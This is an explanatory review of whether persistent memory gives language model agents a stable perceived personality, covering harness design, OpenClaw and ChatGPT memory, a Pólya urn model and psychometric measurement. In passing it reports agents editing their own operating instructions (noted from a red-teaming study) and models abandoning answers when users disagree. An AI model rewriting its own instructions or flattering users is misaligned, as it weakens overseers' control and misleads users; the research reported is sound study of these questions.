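# Persistent memory and the perceived personality of language model agents

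## What the claim says and what would count as a stable personality

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible continuation. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute those probabilities, and an ordinary chat doesn't change them. A model by itself therefore carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Many assistants and companions that run on such models do carry information over, because the surrounding software keeps notes and includes them in the model's later input. Users often describe these agents as having a lasting character, and some researchers attribute this to the notes. The claim is that persistent memory gives an agent a personality that its users perceive as stable. The character might instead come from the trained model, from a written description of who the agent is, or only from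 the user's growing familiarity with it.

### The model, its prompt and its memory

Given a prompt x, a language model yields a distribution p(y | x) over continuations y (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Every call begins from scratch, and the model can use only what is in its context window, the limited stretch of text it can process at once. Engineers measure the window in tokens, pieces of text of about four characters each. The window of OpenAI's GPT-4o held 128,000 tokens, while a typical book comes to about 670,000. Even within one chat, the software provides the continuity. It resends the whole conversation with each new message, and when the conversation outgrows the window, the earliest text is lost regardless of its importance, as Natangelo (2025) explains in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, a proposal for judging whether an AI system remains the same interlocutor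 over time.

An agent is such a model together with the software that runs it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the "harness". The harness assembles the prompt, calls tools and tracks the task's progress. Three parts of the prompt matter for personality. The first is the persona prompt, which is written instructions about who the agent is and how it should behave. The second is persistent external memory, which is text or data that the harness stores between sessions and inserts into later prompts. Natangelo describes this memory as "external storage plus re-injection". The third is the current conversation.

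Each answer is a draw from p(y | P, M, C), where P is the persona prompt, M is the memory and C is the conversation. A memory effect is any change in the answers that results from changing M while P, C and the weights stay the same, and a persona effect is one that results from changing P alone. The model's fixed character is whatever stays the same under every change of P and M. Because each answer is a draw, the same prompt can also produce different answers on two occasions, and any supposed effect has to be larger than this variation.

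The line between P and M is clear in some systems and blurred in others. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran simulated societies of fifty agents, each with a fixed persona prompt and a memory that the agent wrote for itself. *AUGUSTUS* (2025), an agent system with long-term memory of its user, stores the persona text in an editable "core memory" beside facts about the user and gives the model functions for rewriting it. Such an agent can revise its own persona, and once it has, it is hard to tell whether a new manner comes from instructions or from experience.

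*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) lists the research systems that introduced this kind of memory, most of them from 2023. Generative Agents kept records, reflections and plans over long simulations. Reflexion had a model comment on its failed attempts and read the comments before trying again, and Voyager built a library of skills. MemGPT moved text between the prompt and outside storage, as an operating system moves data between fast and slow memory, while MemoryBank let entries fade along a forgetting curve. *Memory Canonicalization* (Vadnere and Lonarkar, 2026) describes how the technique then spread to commercial services such as Letta, Mem0 and Zep, and later became a built-in feature of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

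By early 2026 people were also running always-on personal agents with their own names and files. Some companion programs go further. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of how people configure and experience such companions, describes one called pulse, which revises a stored account of itself and of its relationship with the user.

### What psychologists mean by a trait

Psychologists describe personality mainly through traits. *You never narc alone!*, a paper on models of personality, repeats a standard definition of a trait as a recognisable and fairly lasting difference between one person and others. The requirement of difference is easy to overlook with software. If every copy of a model is equally cheerful, cheerfulness belongs to the model and does not distinguish one user's agent from another's. *A methodology for creating and validating psychological stories* adopts a definition with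 a further condition, that the trait must appear in different situations, so somebody who talks freely with one old friend but is silent everywhere else is not extraverted.

The usual scheme for describing personality is the Big Five, which has five dimensions. Openness covers curiosity and inventiveness, conscientiousness covers order and self-discipline, extraversion covers talkativeness, energy and assertiveness, and agreeableness covers cooperation and trust. Neuroticism is a readiness to feel anxious, angry or low, and some authors reverse the scale and call it emotional stability. The scheme grew out of the adjectives people use to describe character, according to *Does creative thinking contribute to the academic integrity of education students?*, which uses the scheme. That makes it a natural way to classify what users say about an agent, but dimensions found in descriptions of people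 may not be the right ones for a program.

Adult personality is quite stable over the long run. *Primary Emotional Systems and Personality*, a review, cites the conclusion that someone who makes no energetic attempt to change will probably seem the same person ten years later. *How Stable, Really?*, which examines short-term fluctuation, finds moderate consistency over long periods but a great deal of variation between situations. The two findings are compatible if a trait is the average level around which a person's momentary states vary. An agent can therefore have a stable personality without answering every message in the same tone. It may be curt about a software bug and gentle about a bereavement, as long as its average behavior and its way of responding to each kind of situation stay consistent over time.

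Psychologists have argued for decades over how much of behaviour comes from the person and how much from the situation. *Investigating the association between social interactions and personality states dynamics* describes these as two competing perspectives. The boundary between person and situation is at least roughly visible in people, but an agent has no such boundary, because its memory reaches the model as text in the prompt, through the same channel as the user's latest message. Someone therefore has to decide whether the memory belongs to the agent or to its circumstances. Under the claim about memory and personality, memory is part of the agent. That choice is defensible, but anyone who makes it needs to show that the memory acts like a disposition and not just like another instruction.

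The method of measurement also matters. In a self-report, people answer a questionnaire about themselves, while in an observer rating someone else judges them. People have limited insight into their own traits. *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity* draws on a model by the psychologist Simine Vazire, in which some aspects of a personality are clear to other people but hidden from the person, and some are clear only to the person. *Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence* cites earlier work finding that observers agree with one another more than with the person they rate, and that they agree most readily about visible traits such as extraversion.

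*Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* describes patient R. Over a year, his answers to a Big Five questionnaire were slightly more consistent than those of 53 healthy people (a retest reliability of 0.75 against 0.71). But he rated himself an introvert, while his mother and sister independently rated him as more extraverted.

Researchers can likewise assess an agent's personality in three ways. They can give the agent a questionnaire, score its conversations themselves or with another model, or ask its users. Only the users' answers measure perceived personality, meaning the traits that users ascribe to the agent. R's case shows why researchers should not substitute one measure for another. An agent might give the same questionnaire answers every week and still seem like somebody else to its users.

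### Four claims in one

Suppose two agents have the same weights and persona prompt. One has spent three months with a user who jokes a lot, the other with a user who wants short answers, and each has kept notes. The claim that memory has given them stable personalities combines four separate claims, any of which could be false while others are true.

The answers must depend on the memory, so the two agents must differ from each other by more than each differs from itself when asked the same question twice. This requirement is trivial for a question about the user's dog, but it can fail for other questions because stored text has no effect unless it reaches the prompt. In Natangelo's example, a user mentions a food allergy in one session and asks for meal plans four sessions later, when the allergy may still be stored but never reach the prompt.

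The dependence must also be trait-like, meaning that it appears across many subjects the notes do not cover, and in roughly the same direction. If the first agent jokes only because its notes record that this user enjoys jokes, it has learned something about the user, which is personalisation. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines personalisation as the process that lets the same task turn out differently for different users. It adds that a "profile" describes the agent itself in an ordinary agent, but mainly describes the user in a personalised one. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026), a design for companions that develop, requires a persona with a continuing life to have a memory of its own, separate from what the system remembers about its user, which is enough only for personalisation.

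The difference also has to last. Next month the joking agent should still be the more playful of the two, even after more notes have been added, the harness has condensed old ones, and perhaps the subject matter has changed. A memory file that nobody updates will keep an agent's behaviour steady, and the same design paper warns that stale memory can make a persona more consistent and less able to change. But a file that grows every day gives the agent new reasons to behave differently, so persistent notes don't prove that behaviour persists.

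Finally, users have to notice, and they have to attribute what they notice to the agent, which they may do. One companion user in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), a study of privacy, said that the companion "feels more like a person, like it has an identity almost", and compared ChatGPT to a box. The study links this impression to both remembered conversations and the personality that users perceived in companions, so it cannot show which of the two produced it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers and companion chatbots, describes a stable name, a voice, a role, emotional language and memory of earlier exchanges as cues that tend to occur together. It also allows that a companion could preserve memory without seeming to be anybody. Users can also distinguish memory from personality. In *Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents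 via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (2026), 17 participants remarked that the companion recalled things (that one of them liked mangoes, for instance) and 14 that its tone or personality stayed the same. The researchers treated these as separate themes.

A user may also correctly perceive a stable personality in an agent whose memory is empty, because the trained model itself behaves consistently. In that case, memory would not explain the stability the user perceives.

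### Where researchers disagree

Several authors treat memory as a precondition of personality. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PERMA*, a benchmark for agents with memory, write that an agent needs persistent memory to show a consistent personality. They make this claim while reviewing earlier work and do not test it; the "persona" their benchmark measures is a record of the user's preferences. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) likewise states that remembering facts and commitments prevents arbitrary changes of stance. *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* (2026) reports a workshop discussion in which robotics researchers reached a similar view, that a language model could not sustain an identity over time without a record of past interactions. Designers also act on this idea; *Elder-Sim* (2026), a simulator of elderly people, has a layered memory meant to reduce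 drift.

The bolder version of the claim is that experience makes each agent an individual. Van Duijn and colleagues argue by analogy with humans, whose personalities are shaped by experience and changed by severe memory loss. They suggest that agents with better memories may in future acquire "a unique personality". The analogy is weaker than it looks, because human experience changes the brain that does the remembering, while an agent's notes do not change its weights. But it has some experimental support. When Alisch and colleagues exchanged memories between agents, the recipients' behaviour moved about 60% of the way towards the donors'.

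Other authors instead separate what an agent retains from how it behaves. Natangelo lists memory and stability of style as distinct requirements, each necessary but neither sufficient. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heterogeneous Temporal Memory Governance Framework for Long-Term LLM Persona Consistency*, distinguish "remembering" from "being like the same persona". They are still optimistic about memory, and argue that an external store can carry a persona from one model to another.

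Within a single session, retained context can improve a model's work while also changing its manner. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had a long, real programming session in their context with the same models given meaningless filler of equal length. On one representative session, 17 of 23 models moved at least 0.30 points away from their usual assistant manner on a scale from 0 to 3. For example, a model that would normally disclaim preferences might name Python as its favourite language. The retained context also made the models' tool calls on the same task more accurate. Shuffled text or text from an unrelated session shifted the manner by a comparable amount, which is evidence against the idea that a particular history had produced a particular character. These results describe drift during one long session, and notes carried between sessions may have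 different effects.

A fault in a personal agent separated history from persona more sharply. In February 2026, an agent named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traces this to the harness, which sent the conversation history on resumed turns but left out the persona prompt. When Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault with automated check-ins before the user's message, 37 of 40 sessions failed in some way. None of 20 failed when the persona prompt was present on every turn. He concludes that an identity can be represented in the context without the model enacting it. However, Paul kept its identity in all 20 sessions where a rich conversation with a human preceded the loss of the persona prompt. This gives defenders of memory some support, because it shows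 that history can sometimes maintain a persona, at least for a while.

A third explanation is training, rather than memory or the persona prompt. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises work that treats the familiar assistant as a character. According to this work, training after the initial learning from text instils the character but leaves it underspecified, and models tend to return to it. In Fraile Navarro's sessions, the agent that stopped being Paul likewise introduced itself as Claude.

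These positions conflict less than their wording suggests, because "personality requires memory" and "memory is not enough for personality" can both be true. An agent with empty memory whose character users still find stable would refute the first claim. Two agents that differ only in their memories, yet show lasting differences in manner, would refute the view that character comes entirely from training.

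The tests therefore start with how stored text reaches the agent's answers and how the agent behaves when its memory is empty. Experiments then add, remove or exchange memories. The next test is whether a change in behaviour amounts to more than knowledge about the user. It makes sense to ask users how they perceive the agent's personality only after these tests, first without telling them which agent has memory, and then over weeks as memories grow and models change.

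## Trace how stored text reaches the answer

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers move work from the model into the software around it, compares external aids such as an agent's stored notes to a shopping list. The list does not improve the shopper's memory, but it lets the shopper recognize items instead of recalling them. Because the notes affect the agent only through the prompt, any personality that comes from memory has to arise from writing, selecting and reading text, and an investigator can inspect each of these steps.

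### The cycle and its formula

When a message arrives, the harness picks out stored text that seems relevant and adds it to the prompt. After the model answers, the harness, or the model itself through a tool, may add, rewrite or delete memory entries based on the exchange. Any changes affect what the harness can retrieve for the next message.

With P for the persona prompt and M for the memory, as before, let θ be the model's weights and x the new message together with the conversation so far. One turn of the cycle is then

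y ~ p_θ(· | P, R(M, x), x)

M′ = U(M, x, y)

The first line extends the earlier formula for an answer with R, the retrieval rule that selects which part of M enters the prompt. U is the update rule, which produces the next memory, M′. Since M reaches the answer only through R(M, x), even very different memories have the same effect on the answer to a message if R returns the same text from each. Retrieved text only shifts the probabilities of possible answers. Anthropic describes memory files in its programming agent, Claude Code, as context, "not enforced configuration", in the agent's documentation.

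*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple version of both rules. The memory is a list of pairs (q₁, e₁), …, (q_N, e_N), each a past task and what the agent did. R compares the new task with the stored ones, typically by turning each into a list of numbers that represents its content, and returns the K pairs whose tasks are closest. U applies a test π to each finished task and stores the pair if π(q, e) = 1. In many other systems, a language model carries out part of U. It might condense a week of chat into a paragraph, and the memory then holds the model's account of that week.

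### Why copies diverge and early events last

Two copies with the same weights, persona prompt and empty memory have the same distribution over answers to any given message. Once their memories differ, the distributions can differ too. Memories can differ because the copies have different users, but also by chance. Because y is a random draw, two copies can answer the same message differently, and U then stores different records. An experiment therefore needs several agents for each history to distinguish the effect of the history from chance.

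An early event can influence an agent for as long as U preserves some trace of it, which is sometimes longer than the note about the event lasts. Suppose a joke in the first week leads to a playful answer, and the harness stores that answer. The agent can imitate the stored answer even after the joke is no longer in memory. The user may also start joking back, which adds more playful text to the memory.

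A crude model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose every stored answer is either playful or dry, and each new answer copies the manner of one stored answer picked at random. The harness then stores the new answer too. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. If the memory starts with one playful and one dry record, a playful first answer raises the expected share of playful answers from 1/2 to 2/3, where it stays. If the memory starts with a hundred of each, a playful first answer raises the expected share only to 101/201, or about 0.502.

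Real agents also have a default manner, which comes from trained habits and a persona prompt. Suppose a fraction ε of answers ignores the memory and follows this default. Each time the memory grows from n to n + 1 records, the expected gap between the agent's manner and its default is multiplied by 1 − ε/(n + 1). With ε = 0.1, about 63% of a gap that existed at 10 records would remain at 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, and a harness that deletes old records would behave differently. Still, an agent that eventually returns to its default manner can spend years away from it.

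### A hypothetical example: one question, two histories

The two agents from the earlier example, with their three months of notes, are both called Robin here. One talks with Ana, the user who jokes a lot, and the other with Ben, the user who wants short answers. Ana and Ben now each ask their agent about bread, which neither has mentioned before.

| | Ana's copy | Ben's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt, P | You are Robin, a personal assistant. Be honest and practical. | You are Robin, a personal assistant. Be honest and practical. |
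| Retrieved memory, R(M, x) | Ana and I trade puns about her DIY disasters. I named her crooked shelf the Leaning Tower of Pine. | Ben wants the answer first, in two sentences at most. I dropped the greetings and he approved. |
| Message, x | Why did my loaf come out flat? | Why did my loaf come out flat? |
| Likely answer, y | Congratulations on inventing flatbread! Your yeast was probably dead, so try some in warm water before you give it another loaf to ruin. | Probably dead yeast. Test it in warm water first. |

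The advice is the same in both cases, but the manner differs because the harness always includes its notes about the user in the prompt. If the harness instead searched for entries about baking, it would find none in either memory. The two prompts would then be identical, and three months of history would make no difference to the answer.

The memory update can then widen the difference. Ana's copy might record that she laughed at the flatbread joke, which makes a joke slightly more likely next time, while Ben's copy might record nothing. Ben's note, unlike Ana's, also contains an instruction, so his copy may be curt only because he asked it to be.

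### OpenClaw keeps its memory in files

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that connects a model of the user's choice to messaging apps, files and other tools. *ASTELD*, a classification of agent platforms (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), traces it to a weekend project that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. By late April 2026 it had more than 360,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its memory consists of plain text files in a folder called the workspace. Two pages of its documentation, *Agent workspace* and *Memory overview*, describe the layout as of November 2026.

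| File | Contents | When it enters the prompt | Usual source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session | A template, then edits by user or agent |
| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name, general manner and emoji | Every session | A conversation between user and agent at set-up |
| USER.md | The user's preferences, communication style, relationships and projects | Every session, up to 4,000 characters | The agent |
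| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts, decisions and short summaries | Private main session only | The agent and a background process |
| Dated daily notes | Observations and session summaries | When the agent searches for them; the last two days' notes also after a reset | The agent |

Another file, AGENTS.md, holds the operating instructions. The user can open and change any of these files in the settings. The agent can change them too, including its own operating instructions, according to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to break several OpenClaw agents. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* encourages some of these changes with the phrase "yours to evolve", and it includes a request to inform the user of any change.

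As in AUGUSTUS, U can therefore return a new P as well as a new M, so an investigator who wants to measure a memory effect has to make SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md read-only. Measuring gradual drift through such edits requires studies that last for weeks. USER.md also makes P and M harder to separate, because OpenClaw's default instructions have the agent write preferences as commands that begin with words like "Always" or "Never". An agent that turns terse after a month may simply be following a line in that file.

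Text enters the files by several routes. The user can ask the agent to remember something, and the agent also takes notes as it works. When a conversation is about to outgrow the context window, the harness condenses the older messages, but first it gives the agent a silent extra turn to save what is important. A scheduled process, which OpenClaw calls dreaming, later promotes some of the daily notes to MEMORY.md. To qualify, a note must reach a minimum score and have come up in enough searches with sufficiently varied queries. Retrieval thus influences the update, because a note that comes up often can move into the file that loads at the start of every private session, as in the urn model, where common records become more common.

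The default instructions have also changed in a way that directly affects personality. In July 2026, OpenClaw still had the agent save "thoughts, decisions, opinions, lessons learned" in MEMORY.md. By August, the list was events, decisions, lessons and durable facts. The newer wording gives an agent less reason to record its own opinions, which it could then repeat months later.

Much stored text never reaches the model. OpenClaw truncates any file longer than 20,000 characters when it builds the prompt, although the full file stays on disk. In group chats, it leaves out MEMORY.md to protect the user's privacy. According to the May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *System prompt*, helper agents, which the main agent starts for subtasks, receive only the operating instructions and some notes on tools, so they work without the persona or the memory.

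Shapira and colleagues found continuity between sessions "fairly unreliable", though they used an early version. One night an agent named Ash spent forty minutes on a public channel discussing its faulty email with a researcher. The next morning, on a private channel, Ash replied that it had no memory of the conversation. The researcher then pasted in the transcript, which put into x the text that R had failed to supply from M, and Ash apologised in detail for its mistakes.

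### ChatGPT writes a profile in the background

ChatGPT's memory has moved in the other direction, from visible individual notes to a synthesis. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes three stages. The original "saved memories" of April 2024 were entries that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that drew on past chats, also called dreaming but unrelated to OpenClaw's. The 2026 version builds the whole memory with this process, combining information from many conversations and revising it over time. For example, it updates a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore to say that the trip has happened. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel.

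Users can read a summary of these synthesised memories, correct it, and specify which topics ChatGPT should raise and when. Because the summary may not match the text that reaches the model, ChatGPT is harder to study than OpenClaw, where the files themselves are the memory.

The announcement compares answers to the same questions with and without memory. Asked what to buy for automatic flash exposure in underwater photography, ChatGPT without memory gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out compatibility. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and two kinds of flash, and recommends a particular trigger. For a trip to Singapore, it puts restaurants with reservations ahead of food markets because the user dislikes cramped seating. Changing M clearly changes the answers here, but OpenAI chose these examples for an announcement, and they illustrate knowledge of the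 user. OpenAI judges the system on whether it carries facts forward, follows preferences and stays current, and an agent could do well on all three without having any more character than before.

### Who creates the entries

According to OpenAI, saved memories depended on strong cues, such as an explicit instruction to remember something. An audit of real accounts suggests that users seldom gave one. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed data that 80 regular ChatGPT users had obtained under European privacy law and donated. It contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of them. The researchers searched the messages that triggered these entries for words such as "remember", "store" and "save", and found an explicit request in 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked. In conversations that produced entries, roughly one user message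 in eleven led to one.

The 96% is probably a little too high. A keyword search misses requests phrased in other words, and the listed trigger words are English, while 48 of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. The audit also covers the older saved-memories tool. Dreaming does not depend on requests, so users must influence the newer memory mainly through what they talk about and what they later correct.

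Most entries were faithful to the conversation. A language model judge with access to each user's full history rated 77% of them as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the inferences went slightly beyond what the user had said. For example, one person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. If such an inference is wrong, the error can persist because ChatGPT treats the entry as a fact in later answers.

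Dash and colleagues also looked for signs that old entries shape new ones. On average, 70% of an entry's words appeared in the user's messages and earlier entries from the same conversation. When they added material from past conversations, the figure rose to 84%, and they suggest that earlier memories may influence later ones. This fits the formula, in which U takes M as an input, but the evidence is weak because a longer text contains more of any entry's words by chance, and people return to the same subjects whether or not ChatGPT remembers them.

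For personality, the subject of the entries matters more than their accuracy. About half of the entries (52%) recorded something about the user's mental life, most often a wish or preference. Dash and colleagues' sample entries are about the user or the user's projects, and none describes ChatGPT's own manner or opinions. If such entries give ChatGPT a personality, they do so indirectly, through how the model adapts to the person they describe.

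### Agents repeat what they retrieve

Records of the agent's own past work can have a more direct effect. Xiong and colleagues studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one predicted the path of a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on a network. When a new task closely resembled a retrieved one, the agent's output tended to closely resemble the retrieved output. The researchers call this experience-following and saw the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

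The correlation alone is weak evidence, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers even without a memory. A second comparison, using the driving agent, is more convincing. The researchers kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's own past outputs with the correct paths. Performance differed immediately, so the content of the stored outputs was affecting new ones. When the harness stored every output, the gap widened during the run because the agent imitated mistakes in its memory and the harness then stored those imitations too.

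The update rule made a large difference. Each version of the driving agent used the same model, began with the same 180 records and did the same kind of work across 2,000 test cases. Only U differed. With a memory that never changed, the agent succeeded on 40.5% of the cases. Storing everything reduced this to 32.5%, while storing only outputs that passed a strict comparison with the correct answer raised it to 50.9%.

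The driving agent's performance also fell sharply within 500 tasks when the researchers added errors to its initial memory, even though nothing further was stored. Under the strict rule, the agent that started with errors did worse at first than the version with correct records, but it caught up and performed better after about 2,000 tasks.

An agent may retrieve a record without imitating it. Some records resembled the new task but had little effect on the output. A larger memory does not necessarily have more influence either. With strict selection, the driving agent did almost as well with 323 records as with 1,178 (49.8% against 50.9%).

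Experience-following may not be the beginnings of personality. An agent that copies its past answers will presumably copy their tone too, but Xiong and colleagues measured code, driving paths and attack labels, not tone. Their agents also retrieved complete examples of past work, which are easier to imitate than a short note about a user. The effect is strongest where the new task resembles the old one, which makes it look more like a habit than a trait, because a trait would have to carry over between tasks as different as Ana's shelves, her bread and her tax return.

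### What an investigator has to record

To attribute a difference between two answers to memory, an investigator needs a record of everything else that went into them. The record should start with the full prompt, because the files on disk may differ from what the model received. OpenClaw has a command that lists the size of each file before and after cutting, but the investigator still needs the text. The default limit for a single file was 12,000 characters in May 2026 and 20,000 in November, so a MEMORY.md of 15,000 characters could have reached the model shortened in May and whole in November. The record should therefore also include the version and settings of the harness, which determine R and U.

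The memory snapshot has to date from just before the answer. OpenClaw's documentation recommends keeping the workspace under version control, which gives an investigator a dated copy of the files from each commit. Past conversations and the search index are in a database outside the workspace, so they need a separate copy. Asking a test question can also change the memory, so the investigator should either block writing during the test or restore the snapshot before each question to keep earlier questions from affecting later answers.

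The exact model version matters for the prompt as well as the weights. OpenClaw adds different guidance to the prompt for different model families, so switching to another family changes the prompt even if every file stays the same. The guidance for OpenAI's GPT-5 models covers holding to a persona.

The last items in the record are the sampling settings. The most important is usually temperature, which controls how strongly the random draw favours the most likely words. At a low temperature, an agent's answers vary less, so it seems more consistent, whatever its memory contains. Even with every setting fixed, the investigator has to ask the same snapshot the same question many times before comparing it with another snapshot.

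## Measure the agent with its memory empty

An agent with three months of notes may greet its user warmly because of those notes, or because the model greets everybody that way. To measure the effect of memory, an investigator needs to know how the agent behaves without its notes. Comparing Ana's copy of Robin with Ben's is not enough. If Ana's copy is more playful, her notes may have made it so, but Robin may also have been playful from the start and become dry because of Ben's notes. Testing a third copy with an empty memory can separate these possibilities.

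### How to take the baseline

The baseline copy needs the same model version, persona prompt, harness and sampling settings as the copies with memories. For an OpenClaw agent, emptying the memory means removing the user profile, MEMORY.md, the daily notes and the stored conversations, and leaving SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md unchanged. An additional baseline without the persona prompt shows what the model itself contributes, which can differ greatly between models. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models without a persona filled in an eating-disorder questionnaire, and their scores covered nearly the whole scale. Repeated runs of the same model with the same persona usually varied by only 2–4%.

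The harness affects personality scores even when no memory has been added. *PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to four models and two agent frameworks under neutral conditions, before testing whether invented life events would shift the answers. Both frameworks ran on GPT-4o-mini, but AutoGen scored roughly 46 to 50 out of 60 for openness, while CAMEL scored 40.6. Scores varied very little across five repeated trials, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. A researcher who compares a bare model with a full agent would wrongly attribute such a gap to memory.

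The baseline also takes many sessions, and each question should open a new one. Otherwise the conversation itself becomes a small memory.

### Models can copy their earlier answers

*CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested how much conversation history affects seven models' answers to a Big Five questionnaire. The questionnaire has 120 statements, each with five options from A ("very accurate") to E ("very inaccurate"). In one condition every statement opened a new conversation, and in the other all earlier statements and answers stayed in the prompt. The models date from 2022 to 2024: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and three sizes of Llama 3.

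Keeping the history usually made the answers more consistent. When the researchers ran the test three times with the options in a different order each time, GPT-4-Turbo gave matching answers to 45% of the statements in fresh conversations and 91% with the history. But the history also changed the models' profile scores, most of all for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo.

The researchers then falsified the history by replacing every earlier answer with option C, "neither accurate nor inaccurate". The models normally chose C for only two or three of the 120 statements. With the false history, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it every time, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it for 30 to 35 statements.

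Sandhan and colleagues conclude that the GPT models draw partly on an intrinsic personality, while the other two depend on the history. But the result could also mean that some models are more inclined than others to repeat a letter. A false history with the answers of a consistent extravert would have been a better test, because a model that followed it would have had to copy a character and not just a pattern. The models are also old, so the split between them is weak evidence about current ones.

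The experiment still shows why an investigator should restore the memory snapshot before every question. If the harness stores the answers to this week's questionnaire, the agent may repeat them next week and look very stable because of the test itself.

### Repeating a test is not the same as rewording it

At a temperature of zero, a model can give identical answers to identical questions without showing much about its character. In the fresh conversations of the *CAPE* study, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B each repeated their answers to all 120 statements across three identical runs. When the order of the answer options varied, the share of statements with matching answers fell to 37%, 24% and 8% respectively.

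Newer work has found smaller effects of the same kind. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models answered survey questions as simulated people. Reversing the order of the answer options changed 14.3% of Claude Sonnet's answers in a spot check and 22.6% of Claude Haiku's. A baseline therefore needs several question wordings and option orders.

The test also needs opposing statements, because an agent can repeat its answers reliably and still describe itself incoherently. In the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a model called Scout gave the same answers to duplicate personality questions about 93% of the time, compared with about 73% for people. But it contradicted itself on about 21% of opposing statements, as a person would by claiming to be both talkative and quiet.

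### Alpha, the intraclass correlation and the noise floor

Cronbach's alpha measures whether the questions on a scale go together. With k questions, it is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − ΣVᵢ/V_T)

where Vᵢ is the variance of the answers to question i across respondents and V_T is the variance of their total scores. If the questions have nothing to do with one another, V_T equals ΣVᵢ and alpha is 0. If all the answers rise and fall together by equal amounts, alpha is 1. In studies of language models, the respondents are often different models.

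A high alpha does not mean a model will get the same score next week. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), which adapts classical test theory to language models, cites the older point that internal consistency describes the test, not the individual who takes it.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, uses repeated measurements of each agent. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), a study of how alike simulated people become, gives the formula

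ICC = (MS_between − MS_within) / (MS_between + (k − 1) MS_within)

where k is now the number of measurements per agent. MS_within is the average squared variation among repeated measurements of the same agent, and MS_between reflects the variation among the agents' averages. With three measurements each, an MS_between of 0.40 and an MS_within of 0.10, the ICC is 0.30/0.60, or 0.5. Half of the variation then comes from real differences between agents. Below 0.2, more than 80% of it is noise. Researchers also use the ICC to check whether several raters give the same conversation similar scores.

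The ICC depends on which agents are in the sample. Adding one model whose scores are far from the others' raises it, even though the other agents are no steadier. To judge a change in one agent, an investigator needs to know the noise floor, which is how much that agent's score varies when nothing has changed.

Suppose Robin takes an extraversion test with an empty memory in many fresh sessions, and the scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, have a standard deviation of 0.20. The difference between two such sessions has a standard deviation of 0.20 × √2, or 0.28, so about 95% of differences fall within 0.55 points. If Robin scores 0.3 points higher in one session with Ana's notes, the shift is within that range of random variation, while a shift of 0.8 points would be outside it.

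Running more sessions makes smaller shifts detectable. With 20 sessions in each condition, 95% of chance differences between the two averages fall within about 0.12 points, so an average shift of 0.3 is clear evidence. But more sessions don't remove the effects of a questionnaire's wording or answer order. If memory raises the score only when "very accurate" is listed first, the effect is specific to that version of the questionnaire. Both conditions therefore need the same set of versions, and the shift should appear in most of them.

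A noise floor also applies only to the configuration it was measured on. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, retested GPT-5-mini at a temperature of 1 but not Gemini, which ran at 0. The stability figures therefore don't apply to Gemini.

### Questionnaires can part from behaviour

Questionnaires are easy to run and repeat, and models usually return steady profiles, but these profiles often fail to predict what the models do. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared the questionnaire scores of 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with their behaviour in tasks from psychology. The tasks tested risk-taking in a card game, social bias, honesty about confidence, and sycophancy, meaning here a readiness to abandon an answer when the user disagrees. Only about 24% of the links between a trait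 and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Instructions to be agreeable strongly raised the models' self-rated agreeableness but hardly changed their sycophancy. Memory could work the same way. A note that describes Robin as playful might change Robin's questionnaire answers without changing how it behaves in conversation.

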